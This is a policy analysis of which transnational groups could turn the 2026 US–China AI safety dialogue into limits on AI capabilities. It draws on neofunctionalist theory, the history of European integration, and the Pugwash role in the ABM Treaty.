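# Transnational groups that could turn AI safety cooperation into limits on AI capabilities

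## What a constituency for restraint would have to do

Frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, are mostly American and Chinese. The American and Chinese governments each want their own companies to lead, but both also say the two countries need to work together on the risks of advanced AI. They opened official talks on those risks in 2026.

Talks of this kind can produce shared safety work or capability restraint. Shared safety work is joint research, testing, incident reporting or standard-setting by people or bodies from rival countries. Capability restraint is an agreed or imposed limit on how fast or how far AI capabilities advance. If an American and a Chinese laboratory publish a common test for whether a model helps people build biological weapons, but both keep training stronger models at the same speed, they have done shared safety work without restraining capabilities.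 The mildest form of restraint is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance without halting it.

Shared safety work is much easier to agree on than restraint, because it requires little sacrifice and neither side falls behind by doing it. Restraint requires both sides to give up much more, and each has to worry that the other will cheat or benefit more from the delay. So a lot depends on whether safety cooperation tends to lead to restraint, and on who would make that happen.

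A constituency is a group that shares a stake in a policy and works to get it adopted, as farmers do with farm subsidies. Six groups are plausible constituencies for limits on AI capabilities: AI safety researchers, scientific academies and expert panels, government safety institutes (which test advanced models and study their risks), employees of frontier AI companies, the companies themselves (some of whose leaders have asked for AI development to be paced), and insurers.

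### How cooperation spreads

The hope that modest cooperation can grow into something larger has a precedent. In the 1950s, European governments that had pooled only coal and steel founded an economic community within a few years. Political theorists have two accounts of how cooperation spreads this way, which differ over what drives it.

In David Mitrany's theory, functionalism, states set up a common body to do a job, the job determines the body's form and scope, and cooperation spreads because technical needs connect one job to the next. Ernst Haas, who studied the coal and steel community as it developed, thought technical need only partly explained this spread. In his theory, neofunctionalism, cooperation in one sector creates pressures for cooperation in others, and supranational officials (who work for the common body, not for any one government) and interest groups carry those pressures.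 Niemann and Schmitter (2009) point out in *Neofunctionalism* that Mitrany looked for change in popular support, while Haas and the other leading neofunctionalist, Leon Lindberg, looked for it among elites.

A hotline for AI accidents illustrates the difference. A functionalist would ask what else the hotline needs to work. A neofunctionalist would also ask who staffs it, who benefits from it, and what those people will want next.

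Neofunctionalists call the spread of cooperation from one area to another spillover, and they distinguish three types by what drives them.

Functional spillover happens because sectors depend on each other technically. A common market in coal and steel works badly if each country keeps its own transport policy, because the raw materials have to be transported. Governments that want the market to succeed therefore come under pressure to coordinate transport too.

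Political spillover happens when national elites, inside and outside government, conclude that they can get more from joint solutions than from national ones. Haas expected trade unions and business associations, for instance, to shift some of their activity to the European level once decisions about their industries were made there, and to press their own governments for more integration if they liked the results. Lindberg put more weight on civil servants, thousands of whom met in European committees and got used to solving problems together.

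Cultivated spillover comes from the common body's own officials. A mediator from the European Commission can get one government to concede on tariffs and another on farm policy, so that both gain something. The Commission's staff also have their own motive, since each new field of cooperation adds to their powers.

Niemann and Schmitter accept as fair the criticism that the theory assumes countries with developed, diversified economies and democratic politics. China has such an economy but no independent trade unions or opposition parties that could campaign against the government's line, so the Chinese half of any US-Chinese coalition would have to work mostly by advising the government from inside.

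European business associations and unions could hope for larger markets and more prosperity, whereas a constituency for restraint asks governments and companies to give something up. Both sides still gain by slowing down if an unrestrained race might end in catastrophe, which fits the neofunctionalist view that not every game between states is zero-sum. But the gain is an avoided disaster, while the cost is lower revenue next year. European integration did not face this obstacle, so its success is weaker evidence for AI than it first appears.

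Haas at first believed that spillover would be automatic, but later events in Europe did not bear this out. Technical pressure creates an opportunity, but someone still has to act on it.

### Experts and unofficial talks

A group can also do that as an epistemic community rather than as a lobby. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and whose knowledge governments rely on. These beliefs and aims unite its members, who may have no material interest in common. Such a network has the most influence when officials face a technical problem they cannot judge for themselves and the experts all give the same advice. The shared policy aims matter as well as the shared beliefs, because experts who agree that a danger is real but disagree about the remedy can alarm a government without moving it toward any particular policy.

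Official talks between rival countries are called track one. Track-two talks are between unofficial participants, such as academics, retired officials or company researchers, who often report back to their governments. Because these participants don't officially represent anyone, they can explore proposals that no minister could openly raise, but they can't commit anyone to them. Track-two talks can therefore spread an idea to both governments, but someone with some power then has to sponsor it.

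### Incentive, leverage and reach

Three tests help to sort groups that could bring about restraint from groups that merely approve of it.

**Incentive** means that a group gains from restraint itself. People are most likely to misjudge this test at a glance, because many groups gain from safety work, which is easily mistaken for restraint.

A hypothetical testing institute charges $1 million to examine each new model and examines 40 models a year. If the United States and China agreed that independent testers must examine every advanced model before release, and the institute's workload rose to 60 models, it would earn an extra $20 million a year. If the two countries instead agreed to train half as many new models, its workload would fall to 20 and it would earn $20 million less. Even if its staff sincerely cared about safety, they would have a strong financial reason to campaign for the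 testing agreement and none to campaign for the limit.

Changing how a group is funded changes its incentives. An institute with a fixed annual budget would lose nothing from a limit on new models, and one that both governments paid to check compliance would gain from the limit and probably defend it. Neofunctionalists assumed that people act on their interests but revise their view of those interests as they gain experience of cooperation, so a group's incentives can change over time. Incentives also don't have to be financial. People who believe that an AI race could kill them and their families gain a great deal from slowing it, but everyone else receives the same benefit whether or not they helped, which tempts each person to leave the work to others.

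A test works as a limit on capabilities if failing it stops a release or a training run, but it doesn't slow development if failure leads only to a report. The effect of an agreement on "testing before release" therefore depends on what happens to a model that fails.

**Leverage** is the ability to harm or benefit the people who decide. Employees can refuse to work. Insurers can refuse cover or charge more than a client can afford. Scientists can supply or withhold knowledge that a government needs, and they can make a policy more credible by endorsing it. Leverage also depends on who is deciding, since a company's board may respond quickly to a threatened resignation that a head of state would never hear about.

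**Reach** means being present in both rival countries. If a group wins a limit only in the United States, American opponents have a strong argument against it because China has no such limit, and the same is true in reverse. Neofunctionalists also expected groups to build coalitions across national borders. One organisation with members in both countries would have reach, and so would two separate groups that press for the same thing at the same time. A Chinese office that can sell products but cannot speak to officials about policy would not meet this requirement.

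Strength on one test does little to make up for failure on another. A group that strongly wants restraint but has no leverage can do little more than write open letters, while a group with a lot of leverage but no incentive will leave it unused or use it to speed up AI development. Groups can combine, though, with one supplying the motive and another the leverage.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

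Any such group would have to build on existing official contacts, which are recent. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson cited in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that it would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

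The two sides held that dialogue in September during a round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry placed it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Both men also lead for their countries on tariffs. The arrangement gives AI a regular place on a busy agenda, with senior people in the room, but it also exposes AI safety to any dispute over trade.

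Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments formalized the talks. They established a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, promised another exchange by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue is named the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". The Chinese side kept to "AI". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some analysts saw the working-level contacts as a sign that both sides wanted stability to outlast the two leaders' warm relations.

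Governments have published little about how the incident channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists what was still missing in mid-November: who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, and what either government should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes cites, compared the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche worries that without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

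American officials gave mixed signals about the November round. On November 10 Bessent said that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been technical-level conversations and that "we don't have anything to announce on it", as reported in IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

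Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump used the wider summit to oppose global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

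The most specific result became public a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but doesn't mention military decisions. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the Chinese account doesn't include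 that phrase either, and without a published text it is hard to give the claim much weight.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate session. The Korea Times had read the September wording as a reference to the Shenzhen summit itself, in which case the leaders' conversation may have been the exchange. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a November 24 column on what the dialogue should take up next, still carried a caption giving November as the date for the next round. No public report of a separate session had appeared by early December, though the governments may have held one quietly.

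### Does any of it limit capabilities?

No. Nothing that the two governments are publicly known to have agreed limits how fast or how far either may advance AI.

The dialogue is an exchange of views. The incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, and a government could honour it fully while training a more dangerous model than any before. The United States expected the two sides to compare testing methods, but this was not a published commitment, and China's public summary of the September agreement did not list it. The undertaking on military decisions restricts only how AI is used. An army that keeps a human in every major decision may still give that human the most powerful model it can get. Bessent said explicitly that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Before the summit, *US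 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) had likewise described exchanges on testing and incidents, with no commitment to slow development.

US controls on advanced AI chips are one existing policy that does bear on capabilities. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to these chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. If the controls work, they slow Chinese developers. But they are part of the race, because the US imposes them to stay ahead of China, and they require nothing of American companies. They also make it harder to persuade Beijing to agree to mutual restraint, because officials there could reasonably suspect that any American proposal for a limit has the same purpose.

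### Where a group could begin

The official talks offer some openings for spillover, but almost none for cultivated spillover. The governments have announced no joint secretariat, so there are no officials whose careers depend on the dialogue's growth and who could broker the next agreement. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent answer to their own governments.

Functional spillover looks more promising. A channel for serious incidents is of little use until both sides agree on what counts as one. They need a common list of dangerous events, then probably common tests for the abilities that make such events possible, and then a way to share results without giving away secrets. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thought that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust might stall even this. Each of these steps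 would create work for testers and safety researchers in both countries and give governments a reason to listen to them.

Yet every step on that path is more shared safety work. Technical need alone could take the two countries from a hotline to a common set of tests and no further, with the race continuing as before. To get from tests to restraint, somebody has to persuade both governments to bar a developer whose model shows a certain dangerous ability from releasing it, or from training a stronger one, until agreed safeguards are in place. Gilad Abiri comes close to this point in the Caixin column, proposing that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. A duty to run tests and file the results would change little, but a duty to wait until the model passes would be a limit, and would immediately burden frontier companies and their governments. A constituency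 for restraint would have to want a duty to wait and be able to make both governments accept it.

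## How interest groups and officials pushed European integration

In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a single authority. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning, had drafted the plan. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined, and the six governments signed the treaty for a European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. Armies needed coal and steel, so these countries were sharing control of something each could have used against the others. That makes the case a closer parallel to AI than an ordinary trade deal.

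West Germany had an unusual reason to agree. The Allied occupation authorities still limited its steel production, and German businessmen hoped the Community would end those limits, as Kriesberg reported in *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan* (1960). The nearest equivalent today would be an American offer to relax chip controls on China in return for a limit on both countries' AI capabilities.

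### An authority with its own income

Nine people ran the Community's executive, the High Authority. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951, reproduced by CVCE) barred them from taking instructions from any government and from having a stake in a coal or steel business until three years after they left office. They decided by majority vote, and their decisions bound companies directly.

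The High Authority also taxed the industry. It could charge producers a levy of up to 1% of the average value of their output, or more with the governments' approval. Companies paid the levy directly, with a surcharge of up to 5% for each quarter that a payment was late, as Maufort explains in *The resources of the ECSC*. The rate rose from 0.30% in January 1953 to 0.90% that July, according to CVCE's *Changes in the ECSC levy rate (1953-2002)*. At that rate, a company that mined $10 million worth of coal a year would have paid $90,000.

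A government that disliked the High Authority's policies therefore couldn't punish it by withholding money. The ECSC High Authority's *Report on the Situation of the Community* (1953) called the levy "the first European tax". The High Authority's members used their independence cautiously, though. De Feo (2015), in *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*, found that they constantly consulted the Council of Ministers, where the six governments sat, or sought its agreement in advance.

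Interest groups soon gathered around the High Authority. By January 1953 it had 280 staff, a fifth of them interpreters and translators, and about 300 representatives of interested parties sat on its advisory commissions. Two international union federations had opened liaison offices in Luxembourg within three months of the High Authority starting work. The treaty also required a Consultative Committee with equal numbers of producers, of workers, and of consumers and dealers. This gave unions a formal place in discussions that employers and ministries might otherwise have held without them.

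Enforcement was much weaker than the treaty suggests. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, found that governments and companies regularly ignored the rules. France kept controlling domestic steel prices, and companies sold at prices different from the ones they had to publish. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that breaking the price rules was more common than obeying them. It tried to legalise deviations of up to 2.5%, but French and Italian steelmakers challenged this in the Community's own court and won. Fear of the High Authority therefore can't have been the main reason interest groups came to support the Community.

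### How unions, parties and producers responded

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Ernst Haas compared the positions these parties, trade associations and unions held in 1952 with those they held in 1957. He wanted to know whether they were shifting their "loyalties, expectations and political activities" to a new centre, in the definition that Rosamond quotes in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* (2005). His chief finding, quoted in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* (Moravcsik, 2005), was that industries that had opposed integration came to expect benefits from it once they felt that a common authority could solve some of their problems more easily.

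Germany's Social Democrats are the clearest example of a party that came to support integration. They opposed the coal and steel treaty, partly because they thought it would deepen the division of Germany. In 1957 they voted for the Treaties of Rome, which created the European Economic Community and a separate atomic energy community.

Kriesberg's interviews from 1956 and 1957 partly test Haas's claim. Kriesberg approached thirty German business and union leaders in coal and steel. Of the eleven union leaders whose views could be classified, eight had moved from opposing the Community to supporting it, and the other three had supported it all along. Of sixteen business leaders, five had become less favourable and only one had become more favourable. Haas's account fits the union leaders well, but the business leaders, if anything, moved the other way.

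The unions had received some visible benefits. One of the High Authority's first acts was to fund housing for miners. Its studies showed that German workers had a lower standard of living than workers in most of the other five countries, which helped the unions in wage negotiations. The Consultative Committee gave union leaders a role in international economic policy for the first time. Employers, by contrast, had to share power on the committee and fill in forms for the High Authority.

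The two sides also differed in what they still wanted. Most of what employers had gained required the High Authority only to act once or to refrain from acting, for example by not breaking up companies. Union leaders wanted more housing and better working conditions, which required an active High Authority. A group is more likely to press for a stronger institution if it has demands that only a stronger institution can meet.

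Kriesberg found that taking part in the Community's committees also influenced people's views, in a way that had little to do with money. Those who took part most generally thought best of the Community. Some probably joined because they already approved of it. But unions and trade associations had not chosen their national officers for their views on Europe, and these officers were still more favourable than local leaders and ordinary members. A German who suspected that the Community was cheating Germany became less sure after hearing French delegates make the same complaint about France.

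This is a small sample from one country, and the change was smaller than it looks from the numbers. Most leaders on both sides had gone along with the plan from the start, because they expected Chancellor Konrad Adenauer to get it through parliament and preferred to influence its terms. Some apparent converts may only have gone from tolerating the Community to liking it.

### Monnet's Action Committee

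Monnet, the High Authority's first president, announced in November 1954 that he would resign, three months after the French parliament rejected a plan for a joint European army. He concluded that new European projects needed organised political support, and in October 1955 he founded the Action Committee for the United States of Europe. Deschamps tells its history in *The role of the Action Committee for the United States of Europe*. The Committee's members, about a hundred people, included union leaders and the heads of the Christian Democratic, Liberal and Socialist parties of the six countries. In most of the six, these parties together held large majorities in parliament.

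The first goal of the Action Committee for the United States of Europe was a common authority for civilian nuclear power. At their first session in January 1956, members unanimously adopted its *Déclaration commune* (1956) and submitted it to all six parliaments for approval. Guy Mollet attended as leader of the French Socialists, according to CVCE's account of the meeting. Two weeks later he became prime minister of France. In November, under pressure from Monnet and the Committee, Mollet agreed to appoint three "wise men" to draw up a nuclear programme for the six countries.

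The Committee's members, like participants in a track-two dialogue, did not represent any government. But they could tell their parties how to vote, which few academics or retired officials can do.

The Committee got its atomic community, Euratom, but Euratom achieved little. Monnet had thought it an advantage that Europe had no established nuclear industry to defend its own interests, but this also meant that no such industry was pressing for the project. Stronger economic interests supported the common market, which became the core of the European Union, but Monnet opposed it at first. Deschamps writes that Monnet came to accept it as a priority for Germany and the Netherlands and linked the two projects. Moravcsik is harsher, describing Monnet begging Adenauer and other leaders in 1955 and 1956 to kill the customs union. On either account, Monnet, Europe's best-connected lobbyist, put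 most of his effort into Euratom, the less important of the two projects.

### Governments push back

Coal began to pile up unsold in the late 1950s, and prices fell. The High Authority asked the governments to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have legally allowed it to set production quotas. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted its help, but in May 1959 Germany, France and Italy refused. The High Authority had broad legal powers, its own money and years of contact with unions and producers, but it could not set quotas without the Council's consent.

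A larger confrontation came in 1965 in the Economic Community, whose executive was the European Commission. France wanted a permanent way to pay for the common farm policy, which greatly benefited French farmers. The Commission's president, Walter Hallstein, offered one, but tied it to an independent income for the Community and more budgetary power for the European Parliament. This was a classic example of officials attempting cultivated spillover.

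President Charles de Gaulle wanted the farm money without the rest. He also objected to the treaty's rule that from January 1966 the other governments could outvote France on many subjects. When the talks failed at the end of June 1965, he withdrew French ministers from the Council for about seven months. France's main farmers' union urged its members to vote against him in that December's presidential election, which he won only in the second round.

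France came back in January 1966 under the Luxembourg compromise, which in practice let a government block a vote by declaring that a very important interest was at stake. The farmers may have helped bring France back, but Hallstein's package still failed. The governments didn't agree to give the Community its own income until 1970, after de Gaulle had left office.

Haas later called his own theory obsolescent because of de Gaulle, according to *Theorising European integration* (2024). In 1975 Haas wrote that theorists had failed to allow for changes in what people wanted, and that interests favouring integration could give way to others that didn't. He also thought many problems had become too global for a regional body to handle.

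Haas may have conceded too much. In *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance*, Sandholtz and Stone Sweet point to evidence in his own 1975 study that the Community's range of powers had grown since its founding. They also report that trade between members, lawsuits, Community legislation and European lobbying groups all increased steadily through the 1960s and 1970s. Routine integration evidently continued while national leaders refused to take the next big step.

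### The single market

By the early 1980s the Community had long since abolished tariffs between its members, but companies that sold across borders still faced different product standards, customs paperwork and governments that bought from national suppliers. In April 1983 Pehr Gyllenhammar, the head of the Swedish carmaker Volvo, brought together the leaders of large European companies to form the European Round Table of Industrialists. Two members of the Commission attended the founding meeting, including Étienne Davignon, who had spent the previous six years managing a crisis in the steel industry.

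Much of the Round Table's early work was on transport links, such as a tunnel under the English Channel, and it had no plan for a single market at first. Then in January 1985 Wisse Dekker, the head of the Dutch electronics company Philips and a member of the Round Table, presented a plan in Brussels for removing the remaining barriers to such a market by 1990. It covered border formalities, public purchasing, technical standards and taxes.

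Jacques Delors, a former French finance minister, had become president of the Commission that month. Before taking office, he visited the national capitals to find out which large project every government might accept. A common currency, common defence and reform of the institutions all had opponents, but every government could support an open market. Three days after Dekker's presentation, Delors proposed to the European Parliament that the Community remove its internal borders by 1992.

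Arthur Cockfield, a former British trade minister whom Margaret Thatcher had sent to the Commission, turned this into a programme. His White Paper of June 1985 listed about 300 measures, with a timetable running to the end of 1992. The paper made the project look technical and gave companies a list they could use to check their governments' progress.

The heads of government endorsed the White Paper in Milan later that month. The Italian chairman then called a vote on opening negotiations to change the treaty, and a majority outvoted Britain, Denmark and Greece. The governments agreed on the Single European Act in December 1985 and signed it in February 1986. It allowed a qualified majority to pass most single-market laws, so one government could no longer block them. The Act still required unanimity on taxes, the movement of people and workers' rights. The Round Table then pressed governments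 to carry out the programme on time.

### Who was responsible?

Wayne Sandholtz and John Zysman, in *1992: Recasting the European Bargain* (1989), credited the Commission and its allies in big business. In their account, Japanese competition and the failure of national economic policies had made governments open to a European solution, which the Commission and the industrialists supplied. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet say the paper relaunched research on European integration.

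Moravcsik gives governments most of the credit for European integration. In this account, economic changes outside the Community alter what each government wants. Governments then bargain according to their relative power and delegate authority to common bodies so that they can trust each other to keep the deal. Lobbyists or officials who were active shortly before an agreement may have been pushing for something governments were about to do anyway, so their activity doesn't show that the agreement depended on them. Moravcsik also argues that researchers have paid too much attention to cases where officials seemed to succeed.

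The timing of the single market gives this argument some support. In March 1983, a month before the Round Table first met, France gave up its attempt to expand its economy alone. It was the most important government to change course. Delors then chose the project that the governments already found acceptable. But governments that agree on a goal can still fail to agree on a programme, and Cockfield's list and deadline made that less likely. Even Moravcsik accepts that Delors's Commission had a decisive effect on certain aspects of the single market, and calls this nearly the only verified case of its kind.

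Sandholtz and Stone Sweet's case is stronger for everyday rules than for treaties. They argue that the Commission and the Court of Justice routinely made rules that governments would not have agreed to among themselves. In 1979, for instance, a German importer won a ruling from the Court that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur merely because it contained less alcohol than German rules required. The judgment helped establish that a product lawfully sold in one member country could normally be sold in the others, and Cockfield's programme relied on that principle. Governments would have had to agree unanimously to change the treaty to overturn such a ruling. Moravcsik agrees that the Court fits neofunctionalism well but warns against generalising from it to the whole Union.

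Both sides think that economic interests drive integration, and late in life Haas remarked that the core assumptions of Moravcsik's theory were identical with his own. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after the first agreement, and which of them is right seems to depend on the kind of decision. Moravcsik is more convincing on large bargains that each government has to sign, and Sandholtz and Stone Sweet are more convincing on what courts and officials do with the powers those bargains give them. A first American–Chinese limit on AI would be a large bargain, and neither country has accepted a common court or commission for AI. So the European evidence suggests that a constituency would have to change what the two governments want before officials of any common body could do much to help.

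### Where these groups got their power

The groups in the European cases differed in their powers, political access and business support. In 1959 the High Authority had delegated authority and independent funding, but the three largest governments still refused it quotas. The Action Committee had no legal powers, but its members led national parties and were able to get Euratom adopted. Euratom then failed to thrive because few companies expected to profit from it. Conditions were much better in 1985, when only the Commission could propose Community laws, the industrialists had ready access to heads of government, and companies expected to earn more as soon as the next barrier fell.

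The groups behind the single market wanted more trade, but European steelmakers did once accept limits on their output. Demand collapsed after 1974, and steel prices inside the Community fell by 40% in a year. From 1977 Davignon organised minimum prices and production quotas through a new producers' association, Eurofer, but the most competitive mills, around Brescia in northern Italy, refused to follow them, as did some French and German companies. In 1981, after another price war, the governments declared the manifest crisis they had refused to declare for coal. The Commission, which had by then taken over the High Authority's powers, imposed compulsory quotas on about 80% of steel products.

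Alter and Steinberg give several reasons why the governments agreed this time. The governments had all accepted that demand would not recover and that Europe had to close plants. Their own rescue schemes had been expensive and had failed, and the governments could blame officials in Brussels for the pain. The coal and steel treaty was due to expire in 2002, so the Commission could not keep its emergency powers forever. The companies also stood to gain, since steel prices would rise if they all cut production.

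Cheating continued, and governments kept subsidising their own steelmakers. The quotas didn't lead to limits in other industries either. When steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, companies in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked the Commission to step in, but governments refused to give it the power. Alter and Steinberg conclude that Europe had "no constituency for integration per se", only groups for or against particular policies. Steelmakers had accepted quotas in a shrinking market, where they couldn't have sold everything they could make. Under a limit on AI, companies would have to hold back while demand for their product is growing fast.

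## Nuclear scientists and chemical companies: two groups that helped bring about limits

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep only token defences against each other's nuclear missiles. In 1987 about two dozen governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were damaging the ozone layer. Both treaties restricted a technology, whereas European integration mostly freed companies to do more. A network of scientists worked for the first treaty, and a chemical company, DuPont, came to support the second.

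### Why American scientists opposed missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) shoots down an incoming nuclear missile. By the mid-1960s, many of the scientists who advised the American government thought such defences would make both superpowers less safe, even though an ABM might save a city and seems to threaten nobody.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one side builds a defence that can stop 300. The other can restore its threat by adding 300 warheads for less than the defence cost. Both have then spent a lot of money, and if the defence fails, 1,300 warheads will land instead of 1,000. The defence also makes a crisis more dangerous. It can't stop a full attack, but if its owner strikes first and destroys 700 of the enemy's original 1,000 warheads, it can stop the 300 that remain. If both sides have such a defence, each has a reason to shoot first when war looks likely.

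The scientists and strategists who worked on arms control in these years knew each other well. A Harvard–MIT seminar around 1960 included Jerome Wiesner, Paul Doty, Thomas Schelling and Henry Kissinger (Evangelista, 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that American experts like these formed an epistemic community that played a key role in creating a shared international idea of nuclear arms control. No leader had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations depended on the theories and models this community developed.

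Some of its members could also put their views to the president. In January 1967 Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, held a meeting on ABMs. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists Wiesner and three other past or present presidential science advisers among those present.

### How the argument reached Soviet scientists

Soviet and American scientists had almost no way to discuss nuclear policy before 1957, when the first Pugwash conference brought them to a village in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the conference. The Pugwash conferences led to smaller meetings, including those of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, where the Americans had more time to make their case.

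Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* finds strong evidence that the conferences changed some minds. In January 1964, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the case against ABMs. Later that year, after several informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who had met him before and after credited those meetings for the change. Soviet scientists could have read the same case in American journals, but the journals mostly discussed American interests. At the meetings, people they had come to trust explained why a limit would be good for the Soviet Union.

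McNamara had no such success with Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier. Johnson met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967 and had McNamara make the case for a limit over lunch. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin said offensive weapons caused far more tension than ABMs, and mankind had nothing to gain from an agreement that covered only defences. Johnson and McNamara answered that they wanted to limit offensive weapons too. But Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and he complained of a "commercial approach" to the problem. Earlier that year he had told British ministers that if all countries perfected their defences, mankind could live in peace.

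Kosygin also raised Vietnam. He saw no real possibility of disarmament while the United States was fighting there and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Six months later, seven Americans, including Doty, Wiesner and Kissinger, met Soviet scientists in Moscow for three days under Pugwash auspices. The Soviet side, led by the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, proposed an agenda that included ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin". The conversation was more open than the one at Glassboro, and is recorded in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*. Jack Ruina, an American engineer, explained that missiles with several warheads were essentially a way to get through defences, and that Soviet work on ABMs had stimulated their development. He added that the other side might take these missiles for first-strike weapons, because they could also do more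 damage than ordinary ones.

But Alexander Shchukin, who later joined the official Soviet negotiating team, disputed that ABMs had caused the United States to develop multiple warheads. George Rathjens, another of the Americans, replied that this was happening. The Americans had also changed their approach. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian, was pleased that they were discussing offensive and defensive weapons together, which he said they had not done at a 1964 Pugwash conference in India.

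The scientists could not overcome the obstacle of the Vietnam War either. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa called it a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov could not personally imagine an arms agreement while the war went on.

### What had changed by 1972

Official talks on strategic arms began in November 1969, and in May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. It let each country defend only two sites, its capital and one group of long-range missiles, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

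The governments signed it together with an interim freeze on offensive missiles, which partly met Kosygin's main objection. Soviet officials and scientists had all stressed in 1967 that the Vietnam war was an obstacle, but the governments signed while the war was still going on.

The military balance had changed more. In 1967 the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers and was still building, while the United States had no offensive programme under way that the freeze would stop. American officials preparing the case for the agreements admitted that they couldn't compete with the Soviet Union on missile numbers until 1978, and they doubted that an ABM race would get political support at home. A freeze therefore suited the United States, and it gave the Soviet Union formal recognition as an equal.

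### Did the scientists make the difference?

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that transnational groups at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy, because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones. Soviet Pugwash scientists were well connected to the leaders who decided on arms control. Government officials attended the Moscow meeting of December 1967. At a conference that year, a scientist and a military officer in the Soviet delegation disagreed about ABMs, and the leadership noticed.

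In a 1972 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which Evangelista found in the academy's archive, Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty among six agreements that had grown out of Pugwash proposals. This is weak evidence of Pugwash's influence, because he led the Soviet delegation and was reporting on its achievements to the body that oversaw it.

The rival explanation is that the two governments had enough reason to sign without the scientists. They had reached rough parity, the arms race was expensive (especially for the smaller Soviet economy), and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, badly wanted an arms control success. Parity and cost explain well why the superpowers wanted some agreement around 1970, but they explain less well why the strictest limits fell on defences, which Kosygin had thought more humane than offensive weapons.

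Rani's answer depends on what Soviet leaders believed about the technology. If their advisers had all concluded that ABMs would never work, the leaders would have lost little by giving them up, whether or not they accepted that defences were dangerous. If some advisers were still hopeful, the leaders needed another reason to stop, and the scientists' argument was the best one available. Rani considers the two possibilities about equally likely, and the surviving Soviet records are too sparse to show which is right. Soviet negotiators used the American argument in private, but they may have done so only because it was the one their counterparts understood.

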